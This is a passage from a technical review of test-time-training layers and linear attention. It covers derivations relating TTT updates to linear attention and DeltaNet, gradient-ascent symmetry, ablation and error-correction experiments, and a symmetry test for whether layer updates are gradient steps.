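Neither change did much harm, and both slightly improved the language model. Despite appearances, the result for ascent is compatible with the memory account. With a dot-product loss, ascent subtracts v kᵀ from the state instead of adding it, so a linear state returns −v instead of v. This records the value equally well, and a later matrix in the network can reverse the sign.

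Reading with the key still allows retrieval, because a LaCT language model reads its state before writing the current chunk. A token's key therefore retrieves what earlier chunks stored under similar keys. The layer loses only the ability to look up one thing while storing another. The model also has window attention with its own queries. Zhang and colleagues added this attention because LaCT's update treats the tokens in a chunk as an unordered set. Liu and colleagues report no model with the state switched off, so it is unclear how much the language model depends on the state.

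Finally, Liu and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of the trained view-drawing model with t-SNE, a method that arranges vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. In every layer, the queries and keys formed distinct groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner network learns from keys but must then respond to queries unlike them, which would make retrieval unreliable.

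Queries and keys need not look alike in ordinary attention either. Multiplying the first entry of every key by ten and dividing the first entry of every query by ten leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Liu and colleagues do not show the same plot for softmax or linear attention, so the separation between queries and keys is hard to interpret. The separation matters more for LaCT than for a linear layer, because a nonlinear network's outputs are hard to predict far from its training inputs.

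### The theorem

The theorem covers any inner network whose last layer is a matrix with no bias (a constant added to the output). Such a network has the form

f(x) = A φ(x)

where A is the last matrix and φ stands for all the layers before it. Both are part of the state, so both change as the layer reads. Let φ_t be φ after token t, and let

v̂_t = −η_t ∂L_t/∂f

which is the direction in which the output should move to lower the inner loss fastest, multiplied by the step size. By the chain rule, one gradient step changes the last matrix to

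A_t = A_{t−1} + v̂_t φ_{t−1}(k_t)ᵀ

Adding up all the steps and reading with the query gives

o_t = A_t φ_t(q_t) = A_0 φ_t(q_t) + Σ_{i≤t} v̂_i (φ_{i−1}(k_i)ᵀ φ_t(q_t))

The sum has the same form as linear attention, with effective value v̂_i, key φ_{i−1}(k_i) and query φ_t(q_t). Momentum changes only the effective value. If each step adds a fixed fraction μ of the previous step, v̂_i is multiplied by 1 + μ + μ² + …, with one more term for each token after i. For μ = 0.5 this factor approaches 2, which is the overshoot in the earlier Titans example.

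NVIDIA's *TTT as Linear Attention*, a web page about the work, calls the one-step result "exactly the linear attention form". The algebra is correct, but how much it shows depends on what the effective value contains. For the two common losses it is

dot-product loss: v̂_i = η_i v_i

squared-error loss: v̂_i = η_i (v_i − f_{i−1}(k_i))

With the dot-product loss, the layer writes the value itself, as linear attention does, but with the squared error it writes the difference between the value and its own prediction. The theorem therefore covers layers that correct their errors as well as layers that don't, and it doesn't rule out error correction in TTT layers.

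In the two-pair example from the section on token steps, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 2, the delta rule's effective values are 1 and 1.4. Linear attention with these effective values gives 1 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.84 for the first key, the same as the delta rule. But a layer must read its state before it can find the 1.4. *Vision-TTT* (2026) states the same distinction as two theorems for a single-matrix state. Batch gradient descent gives linear attention, while online gradient descent gives linear attention with "adapted" values.

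In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value depend only on the vector that the layer receives for that token, so the state is a plain sum whose terms parallel hardware can add in any order. In the theorem's general form, an effective key depends on φ_{i−1}, which depends on everything the layer has read before. Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that this prevents writing the output as "a simple weighted sum over history". They also count LaCT as linear attention when it normalizes its weights after every update, reasoning that the query still reads linearly from a state that accumulates keys and values. This definition is broad enough to include DeltaNet, so it no longer distinguishes layers that correct their errors from layers that don't.

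As explained earlier, a linear layer trained by gradient descent can also be rewritten as unnormalized attention over its training examples, even though it was trained in the ordinary sense. Rewriting a TTT layer as linear attention therefore can't settle whether "training" is a good word for what happens inside it. The rewriting does show when a TTT layer is linear attention. The loss must be the dot product, only the last matrix may change, and no nonlinear operation may be applied to the gradients or weights along the way. Then φ is a fixed function, the effective values are the original values times their step sizes, and the state is a plain sum.

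### Why gradient ascent can work

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, explains the ascent result precisely. Hu assumes that the inner loss is the dot product, the last layer has no bias, and the network multiplies the layer's output by a matrix P before using it. One model ascends, starting from last-layer matrix A_0. The other is the same except that it descends, starts from −A_0, and uses −P in place of P. Hu proves that the two models give identical outputs at every token.

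The proof compares their gradients. Let Θ stand for the weights inside φ, and J for the matrix of derivatives of φ(k) with respect to them. The gradients of the dot-product loss are

∇_A L = −v φ(k)ᵀ,  ∇_Θ L = −Jᵀ Aᵀ v

The gradient for the last matrix, A, does not contain A itself, so it is the same in both models. One model adds it and the other subtracts it, so their last matrices remain opposites. The gradient for the earlier layers changes sign when A does, but the models also step in opposite directions, so the two sign changes cancel and the earlier layers stay identical. The minus signs in −P and −A also cancel at the output.

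Every model of this kind that uses gradient descent therefore has a counterpart that uses gradient ascent and computes the same thing. Outer training can find either one, so similar performance after retraining does not show whether the layer has a memory. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the learned value projection absorbs the sign, but they treat the result as evidence against memorization. The proposition does not guarantee that the two versions will perform equally well when trained separately. Whether it applies to a whole network also depends on how the network combines the layer with its other parts. For example, Hu found that the ascent option in the ViTTT code reverses the updates of the gated network but not those of the convolution, so the ViTTT result above comes from a partial reversal.

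With the squared error, gradient ascent and descent no longer give results that differ only in sign. Starting from a zero state, and apart from an overall sign, ascent writes the value plus what the state already returns for the key, while descent (the delta rule) writes the value minus what the state returns. In the two-pair example, ascent's second write is therefore 2.6 instead of 1.4. The state then returns 3.2 for the second key and 2.56 for the first, when the correct answers are 2 and 1. At the second key, ascent doubles the interference that occurs in linear attention, while the delta rule removes it.

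Hu tested this case by training a small model under each sign. The model saw twelve labelled examples from eight classes, stored them in a state that started from zero, and then had to classify a new example. Averaged over three training runs, the model classified correctly 79.5% of the time with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Outer training only partly compensated for ascent. The experiment used a single configuration of a toy model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models.

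### From LaCT to linear attention, one step at a time

The ablations of Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence than their theorem, because they test whether the more elaborate parts of the inner learner help. Starting from LaCT and ViTTT, they removed components one at a time until only linear attention with a learned starting state remained. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it. If a design lacked the component removed in a given row, the table repeats its figure from the row above.

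| Change | Language, perplexity | New views, decibels | Images, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63 |
| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| Remove per-token step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39 |
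| Remove Muon (for ViTTT, gradient normalization) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that these layers benefit from training a network as they read. Only the last layer of the state changes during reading, so φ is a fixed function learned in outer training. The results were still as good as or better than the original's on all three tasks, so updating the earlier layers did not help.

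Liu and colleagues give two different estimates of how much performance drops when the model is fully reduced to linear attention. In their introduction, they report differences of 0.87 in perplexity and 0.24 decibels and describe these as the advantage of "the full TTT model", but both are measured from the model that updates only its last layer (15.93 and 25.97). In their results section, they report differences of about 0.4 and 0.2, measured from the original model (16.43 and 25.94).

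In the language model, the loss in quality comes from the last step, removing Muon, which raises perplexity by 0.83, or about 5%. Just before that step, the model's state is a single matrix with no momentum and no per-token step sizes, and its perplexity of 15.97 is better than the original's. Muon is therefore the only part of the optimizer that clearly helps the language model, and linear attention does not have it. Muon is also the component that fits the rewritten formula worst. It acts on a whole gradient, summed over many tokens, whereas the formula of Liu and colleagues applies Muon to each key-value product separately and then adds the results. In the earlier example of a chunk with one frequent and one rare pair, Muon writes both equally strongly, but the formula would write the frequent pair a hundred times as strongly as the rare one.

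The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. If Hu's symmetry holds for the whole LaCT language model, the ascending and descending versions of the model can represent the same functions, yet their perplexities differed by 0.24. Chance and the details of outer training could easily account for that gap, and several steps in the table are smaller.

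The simplifications let the layer process all the chunks in parallel, because no gradient depends on the state once only the last matrix changes and weight normalization is gone. The parallel version of this simplified layer ran up to four times as fast as the sequential version. Training the whole language model became 1.19 times faster, with similar results.

The experiments cover two designs, and the theorem requires a linear last layer. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which meets the theorem's conditions, but they have not tested Titans. TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP do not strictly meet the conditions, because they normalize the output of their last matrix.

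### Error correction in TTT-Linear

Hu examined TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, which use a squared-error loss, while Liu and colleagues experimented only on models with a dot-product loss. Their results do not contradict each other because they concern different inner losses.

TTT-Linear's loss is not the plain squared error of the delta rule, however. The layer first applies layer normalization to the state's output z, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation s. Call the result ẑ. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset b. It also adds the key back at the end, so the remaining target is v − k:

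y = γ ⊙ ẑ + b,  L = ½‖y − (v − k)‖²

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Hu derives the gradient with respect to z:

g = (1/s) P[γ ⊙ (y − (v − k))]

P removes a vector's mean and its component along ẑ. It appears because adding the same constant to every entry of z, or rescaling z, leaves ẑ unchanged, so moving z in those directions cannot lower the loss.

At the start of outer training, every gain is one and every offset is zero, so y equals ẑ. P removes everything along ẑ, so the gradient has no explicit term that subtracts the prediction, even though the loss is a squared error, apart from a tiny remainder caused by a constant that prevents division by zero. An explicit subtraction term appears only as outer training makes the gains unequal or the offsets nonzero.

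Unequal gains do not guarantee that the prediction contributes to the gradient either. In an example from Hu, ẑ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the offsets are zero. If the squared gains are (1, 2, 1, 2), the prediction still cancels completely. If they are (1, 1, 2, 2), it leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)/s. The gains have the same spread in both cases, so the gradient's make-up has to be measured on real inputs rather than inferred from the learned gains.

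Hu measured the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction in three released models, two TTT-Linear and one TTT-MLP. On average, its length was 25% to 32% of the length of the whole gradient. The parts of the gradient can point in different directions and partly cancel, so these percentages are not shares of a total. Still, trained layers clearly subtract a prediction.

To test how much this matters, Hu altered the updates of the two TTT-Linear models while they processed *War and Peace*, keeping all the permanent weights fixed. In one version, Hu also rescaled each altered gradient to the length it would have had with the prediction included. The table gives perplexity.

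| Change to the update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, gradient length restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| State frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Freezing the state multiplied perplexity by 4.2 and 4.5, so these models depend heavily on updating the state as they process tokens. Removing the prediction raised perplexity by only about 3%. Restoring the length of the gradient made little difference, so step size alone did not cause the increase. Removing the prediction slightly raised or even lowered perplexity near the start of each 2,048-token stretch, and generally raised it more later on. That pattern would fit uncorrected errors gradually building up in the state, though Hu did not test this directly.

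Reversing the sign was disastrous here, unlike in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, because the permanent weights were not retrained after the change. This result does not favour the memory account over linear attention, since a trained linear-attention model would presumably also fail if its state suddenly returned −v instead of v, and would also do worse if its state stopped changing. Of the interventions in the table, only removing the prediction helps distinguish the two accounts.

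The 3% measures the effect of removing one explicit term, not the full value of error correction. The remaining target term still passes through P, which removes any part of the target that lies along the current prediction. If ẑ already points in the target's direction, the remaining update is zero. The altered layer therefore still writes only what is missing, at least in direction, so removing the term does not turn TTT-Linear into linear attention. However, a model trained without the term from the beginning might lose less than 3%.

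The evaluation used a single book, which may well have been in the models' training data. Hu did not run the same interventions on TTT-MLP. Removing the prediction also removed the contribution of the learned offsets. Predicting the text of a novel is an indirect test of whether a layer can replace an outdated fact with a new one.

Hu simulated that case without a language model to see what error correction should do. The simulation stored one random value under a key and then another under the same key, with a little noise in each copy of the key. The delta rule with step size one mostly returned the newer value, while additive writes returned neither value more strongly than the other. With small steps, the delta rule's advantage takes far longer to appear. In the trained TTT-Linear models, the step size times the squared length of the key was typically between 0.001 and 0.04. If this product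 is 0.02 under the plain delta rule, fifty writes of an old value followed by fifty of a new one leave a state that returns 0.64 of the new value plus 0.23 of the old. This calculation does not apply exactly to TTT-Linear, which uses normalization and chunked updates, but such small steps may partly explain why subtracting the prediction matters so little.

### Later comparisons of losses and deeper states

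In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with each inner loss, which avoids the problem of altering a finished model. The models used a single-matrix state, a forgetting gate and chunks of 256 tokens. At 160 million parameters, the next-token loss was 3.0380 with the squared error and 3.0383 with the dot product. At 410 million, it was 2.7949 and 2.7938 respectively. In larger models trained on more text, neither inner loss led to consistently better recall of facts from a passage. Subtracting the prediction brought no measurable benefit, which supports the practical side of Liu and colleagues' argument.

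The setting allowed little benefit, however, because writes within a chunk do not correct for one another and the step sizes began outer training at about 0.001. When Tang and colleagues started the step sizes near 1, the squared error did much worse than the dot product (3.30 against 3.05 at 160 million parameters), probably because many large corrections at once overshoot. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that cutting the chunks to 16 tokens greatly improved TTT-Linear, since smaller chunks let the layer correct its errors more often.

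Tang and colleagues also found no benefit from deeper states. Replacing the single matrix with two raised the loss from 3.04 to 3.13, and adding a nonlinear function between them barely helped. One reason they give is that many pairs of matrices can represent the same function. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged but alters the next gradient step, so outer training has to find a pair that also trains well.

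A nonlinear state can be valuable in other circumstances. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax attention in a trained image classifier that was 72.1% accurate. With the old weights frozen, accuracy was 3.7% with linear attention and 66.0% with a two-layer TTT state. However, the TTT layer had new weights to train and linear attention had none. When linear attention was given learned transformations of its queries and keys, it reached 24.4%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised that version to 66.2% and the two-layer state to 68.1%. The nonlinear state is much easier to substitute for softmax attention, but most of its advantage disappears once the rest of the network can adapt.

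Li, Han and colleagues (2026), from the same group, have since suggested in *DeltaTTT* why deeper states do less well than hoped in language models. They compared two versions of a LaCT-style language model with half a billion parameters. One took each gradient at the current state, as usual. The other took every gradient at the starting state, which makes the effective keys and values independent of what came before, as in linear attention. On three tests of finding a single fact hidden in a long text, the second version scored higher on the easiest (90.9% against 44.9%) and lower on the other two (15.8% against 28.1%, and 7.0% against 11.8%). Its higher average, 37.9% against 28.3%, therefore came entirely from the easiest test.

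They then fitted a matrix and a two-layer network to the same key-value pairs, taken from a trained softmax-attention model. After one pass through the pairs, the matrix could have the lower error. The network needed several passes to benefit from its greater capacity, but a TTT layer makes only one. Their remedy, also called DeltaTTT, gives each of the network's two matrices its own delta rule, with the value as the target for both. This raised the retrieval score to 50.5%, compared with 40.5% for a DeltaNet with a learned starting state and 25.0% for one that starts from zero.

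Li and colleagues also measured how well such states fit the pairs that each model produces on a text of 32,000 tokens. Over the text, the squared error fell by 82% in DeltaTTT, 76% in the DeltaNet with a learned start and 71% in the DeltaNet that starts from zero. So the states in these models do learn the pairs in the sense of the squared-error loss. The models that fitted their pairs better also retrieved better, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they added inner steps to finished models. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but here outer training had prepared each model for the updates it would make.

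## Whether one layer can be described both ways

A single layer of plain linear attention can be correctly described as gradient descent across positions or across depth, even though the number of steps differs. On a text of a thousand tokens, the layer takes a thousand steps in the first description and one step in the second. Both are correct because they use different losses that happen to produce the same state.

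### One state, two derivations

Let the text contain T key-value pairs. Linear attention starts from S_0 = 0 and ends with

S_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} v_t k_tᵀ

Across positions, the layer can be described as online gradient descent on the dot-product loss −⟨v_t, Sk_t⟩, with one step for each key-value pair. The gradient with respect to S is −v_t k_tᵀ at every S, so T steps of size one add the T products v_t k_tᵀ in order and end at S_T.

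For the single step, take the squared-error loss on all the pairs together, ½ Σ_t ‖Sk_t − v_t‖². Its gradient is

Σ_t (Sk_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

At S = 0, Sk_t is zero and the gradient is −Σ_t v_t k_tᵀ. One batch step with step size 1 therefore moves the state from zero to S_T, which completes the proof. Sun and colleagues prove the batch part of this result, with a step size of ½ because their loss lacks the factor ½.

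The argument holds at every token, not only the last. Taking t online steps gives the same state, S_t, as taking one batch step on the first t pairs. Recording every state and output of the layer would therefore give no reason to prefer either description.

Expanding the squared error shows why the two losses agree:

½‖Sk − v‖² = −⟨v, Sk⟩ + ½‖Sk‖² + ½‖v‖²

The first term is the dot-product loss and the last is a constant. The middle term penalizes long outputs, but its gradient is zero at S = 0, so it has no effect on a learner that computes its only gradient there.

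From a nonzero starting state S_0, the batch step writes v_t − S_0k_t instead of v_t. If keys and values are linear projections of the token's vector x_t, then v_t − S_0k_t = (W_V − S_0W_K)x_t, so linear attention would write the same vector if its permanent value matrix were W_V − S_0W_K instead of W_V. The block −ηΦ_0 in Proposition 1 makes this adjustment.

### The second step

The descriptions separate as soon as the layer, or a stack of layers, takes a gradient somewhere other than zero. In the two-pair example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 2, the first batch step gives (2.2, 1.6), the state of linear attention. This state overshoots the targets by 1.2 and 0.6. A second batch step of size one adds

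−1.2 × (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.56, −0.48)

and arrives at (0.64, 1.12). The delta rule's two online steps ended at (1.84, 1.12).

| Steps from zero | State | Answer for k₁ (correct: 1) | Answer for k₂ (correct: 2) | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch step | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Two batch steps | (0.64, 1.12) | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.324 |
| Two online steps | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 | 0.353 |

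Two batch steps leave some error on both pairs, while the delta rule leaves all its error on the older pair. Their losses are close, but the ranking means little. If the pairs arrive in the opposite order, the delta rule ends at (1, 1.6) with a loss of 0.007, while the batch result stays the same. The batch steps also compute four gradients, while the delta rule computes two. A second pass through the pairs in the original order would bring the delta rule to four gradients and a loss of 0.046.

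A layer can also be described both ways when its optimizer is exact. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) treats linear attention as a batch solver and DeltaNet as an online one. To account for overlaps between keys, it corrects the query in linear attention and the write key in DeltaNet. With the exact correction and a zero starting state, the corrected layers are the two forms of the mesa-layer derived earlier, so their outputs agree.

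With an approximate correction, the outputs differ again. Tumma and colleagues use only the diagonal of the overlap matrix, which takes much less computation to invert. In the two-pair example, with a negligible penalty, the corrected linear attention then produces outputs as if its state were (1.62, 2.5), while the corrected DeltaNet reaches the exact solution, (1, 1.75). DeltaNet is exact here because the first key happens to lie along an axis, so the diagonal misses nothing when the second pair arrives. The example still shows that a description such as "least squares with an approximate correction" must also state whether the solver is batch or online to identify one layer.

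### Chunk size as a dial

The chunked updates of TTT layers cover the range between the two. Suppose a text contains the first pair, the second pair, and then both again, and a layer with a single-matrix state takes steps of size one on the squared error. The table shows the final state and its loss on the two distinct pairs for three chunk sizes.

| Tokens per chunk | Steps | Final state | Loss |
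|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four online steps | (1.30, 1.52) | 0.046 |
| 2 | Two batch steps | (0.64, 1.12) | 0.324 |
| 4 | One batch step | (4.4, 3.2) | 10.9 |

The layer is DeltaNet at the smallest chunk size and linear attention at the largest. With two tokens per chunk, each chunk holds both pairs, so the layer takes exactly the two batch steps worked out above. It takes them while moving along the text because the text contains the same two pairs twice. The large loss in the last row is partly due to step size, since a step size of one is too large for four pairs at once. Half that size would give (2.2, 1.6) again.

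Sun and colleagues distinguish two routes by which an earlier token can influence a later state. The first, through the running sum, is always available. The second, through the gradient, is available only when the earlier token belongs to an earlier chunk. Linear attention lacks the second route at every chunk size because the gradient of the dot-product loss does not depend on the state, so changing the chunk size does not change the result.

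In DeltaNet's block algorithm, chunk size affects only the speed. As Tumma and colleagues set out, the algorithm finds all the corrections in a chunk by solving one system of equations. For the two pairs, calling the corrections u₁ and u₂, the system is

u₁ = 1,  0.6u₁ + u₂ = 2

and its solution is 1 and 1.4, the same corrections that the delta rule computes one at a time. The steps of an optimizer are therefore steps in a derivation. The hardware need not carry them out in that order.

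### Five things to specify

Because one state can be derived in two ways, the claim "this layer performs gradient descent" is incomplete unless it specifies the variable that changes, the loss, the data, the starting point, and what counts as a step. The table lists these for DeltaNet, the clearest example of a layer that can be read as gradient descent across positions, and for a stack of layers that works as von Oswald and colleagues propose.

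| | Across positions | Across depth |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The state S, a matrix that the layer stores | The model Φ, present only through its effect on the activations |
| Loss | Squared error on the current pair | Squared error summed over all pairs so far |
| Data | One new pair per step, used once | All pairs up to the current position, used again in each layer |
| Starting point | S_0, at the start of the text | Φ_0, at the bottom of the stack, separately for each position |
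| Step | One token | One layer |

The left column describes plain linear attention if we change only the loss, to the dot product. The right column also describes it, with a single layer and Φ_0 = 0. But the entries in a column depend on each other, so mixing the columns can describe a different computation. For example, taking one online step per token on the squared error gives DeltaNet, not linear attention, even from a zero start.

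von Oswald and colleagues call Φ "an implicit type of fast (i.e., sequence-specific) weights", which makes it sound like the state, but each position has its own Φ. The same researchers describe DeltaNet as "hardwired to do one gradient descent step per time point", so they too use both readings, for different networks.

The final state does not determine the training examples that produced it. The state (2.2, 1.6) could also have come from a single pair with key (2.2, 1.6) and value 1. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* makes the same point about trained weight matrices, which can be decomposed into keys and values in more than one way. Describing the layer in terms of training examples is informative only if the examples are the keys and values that the layer computed.

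### Whether the description is empty

A description can fill in all five entries and still be uninformative, because any additive write is a gradient step on some dot-product loss, as noted earlier for nested optimizers. If a layer adds a matrix M_t that does not depend on the state S, the loss is −⟨M_t, S⟩, where the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. This is true even if M_t is random noise. Saying that linear attention descends a dot-product loss therefore adds nothing to saying that its writes do not depend on the state. Even the direction of the step can be arbitrary, as the retrained gradient-ascent models of Liu and colleagues illustrated.

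Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, raise a similar problem for learning rules in general. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others, but never turns a downhill step into an uphill one. They show that nearly any rule that lowers a loss has this form, provided its steps are small enough. They mention that their setting includes in-context learning, with layers as the steps.

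The proof constructs the matrix afterwards to fit the update. Suppose the direction of steepest descent is (1, 0) and the rule moves by (1, 3), which is mostly perpendicular to it. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 10) turns (1, 0) into (1, 3). If the matrix can be chosen freely, "gradient descent" means only that the update lowers the loss. A stronger claim requires fixing the step sizes in advance, and the obvious choice is the same size in every direction.

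### The symmetry test

For plain steps there is a simple test, and not every layer passes it. Let s be one row of the state. If the write depends linearly on the state, it has the form

Δs = c − sA

where c and the matrix A depend on the token but not on s. Suppose this is a gradient step of size one on some function L that does not itself change with the current state. Then differentiating once more gives

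A_ij = ∂²L / ∂s_i ∂s_j

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so A must be symmetric (A_ij = A_ji). This means that raising the first entry of the state changes the write to the second by the same amount as raising the second changes the write to the first. Conversely, if A is symmetric, the loss L = ½sAsᵀ − csᵀ produces the write.

The test has a precedent in reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning estimates future reward by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) explains that the matrix in its average update is not always symmetric, so the update is not in general the gradient of any function. The method still works, and the paper proves that its average update makes exactly as much progress towards the solution as half the gradient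 of a certain quadratic loss, where progress is the dot product of the update with the direction to the solution. An update that fails the test is therefore not plain gradient descent, but it can still learn.

Linear attention passes trivially because A = 0, which Irie and Gershman express by saying that its state transition matrix is the identity. For the delta rule, A = β kkᵀ, which is symmetric because its entry in row i and column j is β k_i k_j. Only some kinds of dependence on the state can come from a fixed loss, and the delta rule's is one of them, so the squared-error description is informative. Gated DeltaNet passes too, since its forgetting gate only rescales that matrix and adds a multiple of the identity.

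The result depends on what counts as a step. Each step of the delta rule passes, but two together usually do not. In the two-pair example, with write strength one, the two steps multiply whatever the state held before by

(I − k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − k₂k₂ᵀ) = [0, 0; −0.48, 0.36]

which is not symmetric. No fixed loss can therefore turn the two online steps into one plain gradient step that is right for every starting state. Two batch steps multiply the old state by [0.36, 0; 0, 0.36], which is symmetric, so they can be merged in this way. This is a sharper difference between DeltaNet and a batch learner than the numbers in the earlier table, because choosing a different loss does not remove it.

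Kimi Delta Attention fails for the same reason if forgetting and correcting are counted as a single step. Its A contains the product D_t k_t k_tᵀ, which is symmetric only if the forgetting rates are equal wherever the key is not zero. Forgetting and correcting each pass when treated as separate steps. The layer in *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fails for a different reason. It keeps an ordinary linear-attention state and a second state that sums the first one's errors. The first state affects writes to the second but not the reverse, so no loss on the two together yields both updates as one plain step.

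### Gated DeltaNet-2

In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet-2, the correction itself fails the test. The delta rule uses one number, β_t, to decide both how much to erase and how much to write. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1, an erase gate b_t with one entry for each key dimension and a write gate w_t with one for each value dimension. With S̄_t = S_{t−1}D_t for the state after forgetting, the update is

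e_t = b_t ⊙ k_t,  z_t = w_t ⊙ v_t

S_t = S̄_t + (z_t − S̄_t e_t) k_tᵀ = S̄_t (I − e_t k_tᵀ) + z_t k_tᵀ

The layer looks up the old content with e_t but writes the difference under k_t. If every entry of both gates equals β_t, the layer is Kimi Delta Attention. Other layers also separate the lookup from the write. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) describes an earlier recurrent layer with a more general transition matrix, and *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) adds an erasure at one address before an ordinary delta-rule write at another.

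For the second pair of the example, suppose the erase gate is (0.5, 1), the write gate is 1 and nothing is forgotten. The lookup key is then (0.3, 0.8). The state (1, 0) returns 0.3 for it, so the layer writes 1.7 and ends at (2.02, 1.36), between the delta rule's (1.84, 1.12) and linear attention's (2.2, 1.6). The matrix in the symmetry test is

A = e kᵀ = [0.18, 0.24; 0.48, 0.64]

The off-diagonal entries of A differ, so this update is not a plain gradient step on any fixed loss. In general, A is symmetric only if the erase gate has the same value at every coordinate where the key is nonzero.

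Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless give an objective that the new state minimizes exactly:

‖S − S̄_t‖² − 2⟨Sk_t, z_t − S̄_t e_t⟩

The objective contains the finished correction, z_t − S̄_t e_t, as a constant computed from the current state, so one has to rebuild it at every token, after working out the update it is meant to explain. Any update can be described this way, because if a layer adds M to S̄, the result minimizes ‖S − S̄‖² − 2⟨M, S⟩. Hatamizadeh and colleagues list objectives of this form for DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and several other layers. The list makes it easy to compare what each layer writes, but it is not evidence that any of them optimizes something.

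There is a better defence of Gated DeltaNet-2 as an optimizer, if one allows a different step size for each key dimension. Take the squared error at the lookup key, ½‖Se_t − z_t‖², whose gradient is (Se_t − z_t)e_tᵀ. Multiplying column j of this gradient by 1/b_j turns e_tᵀ into k_tᵀ, and the step becomes exactly the layer's update. (The gates come from a sigmoid, so they are never quite zero.) The step multiplies the error at the lookup key by

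1 − Σ_j b_j k_j²

which lies between 0 and 1 for a key of length one. In the example the factor is 0.18, and the error shrinks from 1.7 to about 0.31. The loss is now fixed before the step, and the layer really does reduce it. The step sizes are peculiar, however. The less a gate erases in some dimension, the larger the step there, which is not how anyone would choose step sizes for an optimizer.

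Unequal step sizes are not suspicious in themselves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, give DeltaNet one for each key dimension on purpose, and adjust them as the layer reads:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)(d_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ

This update also has an asymmetric matrix, yet it descends the ordinary squared error, so an asymmetric matrix rules out only plain gradient steps. At 1.3 billion parameters, a measure of the error remaining after a write was 0.265 with this update, compared with 0.432 in DeltaNet, while perplexity was about the same.

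With keys of length one and write strengths up to 1, Gated DeltaNet-2's asymmetric erasure can also lengthen a row of the state, whereas the delta rule's never does. In the example, the row (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to the key, so the delta rule would leave it unchanged, but Gated DeltaNet-2 turns it into (0.944, −0.408), which is about 3% longer. Repeated over thousands of tokens, such growth could explain the training failure that *KDA+* reports.

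The extra freedom seems to help when training succeeds. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On six retrieval tasks built from real documents, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 29.9%, compared with 28.7% for Kimi Delta Attention and 28.1% for Gated DeltaNet, though a transformer reached 38.1%. They also trained two altered versions. One used a single erase strength for all key dimensions, which makes the correction symmetric again. The other kept both sets of gates but applied the erase gate to the query and added new content without looking up the old. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on needle-in-a-haystack tests.

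| Version | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | One fact, 4,000 tokens | One harder-to-store fact, 2,000 tokens | Several competing facts, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 15.90 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 37.8 |
| Single erase strength | 16.55 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| No correction | 16.28 | 85.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues take the last row as evidence that correcting the state matters, and removing the correction does hurt retrieval. But the symmetric correction did no better than no correction on two of the three tests, and its perplexity was worse. There is only one figure per version, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the correction helped most in a form that is not a plain gradient step, so resemblance to gradient descent is a poor guide to which layer will do best at retrieval.

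## Whether more layers can do the work of more token steps

A stack of plain linear attention layers can compute exactly what one DeltaNet layer computes, if it has enough layers. The causal mask stops earlier tokens from receiving information from later ones, so the stack ends at the state that DeltaNet reaches by correcting its errors token by token. Without the mask, the layers would take successive batch gradient descent steps towards the least-squares solution.

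### From stacked layers to the delta rule

Suppose that each of T example tokens holds a key k_j of length one and a remaining error r_j, which starts as the value v_j. As in the depth construction described earlier, every layer uses the remaining errors as its values and subtracts what it reads. With step size one and a causal mask that includes the token itself, each layer computes

r_j ← r_j − Σ_{i≤j} r_i (k_iᵀk_j)

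Because the key has length one, the term with i = j equals r_j and cancels the old error. Only the overlaps with earlier keys remain:

r_j ← −Σ_{i<j} r_i (k_iᵀk_j)

Let L be the matrix whose entry in row j and column i is k_iᵀk_j when i < j, and zero otherwise. Let r be the matrix of all the tokens' errors, one per row. Each layer replaces r with −Lr.

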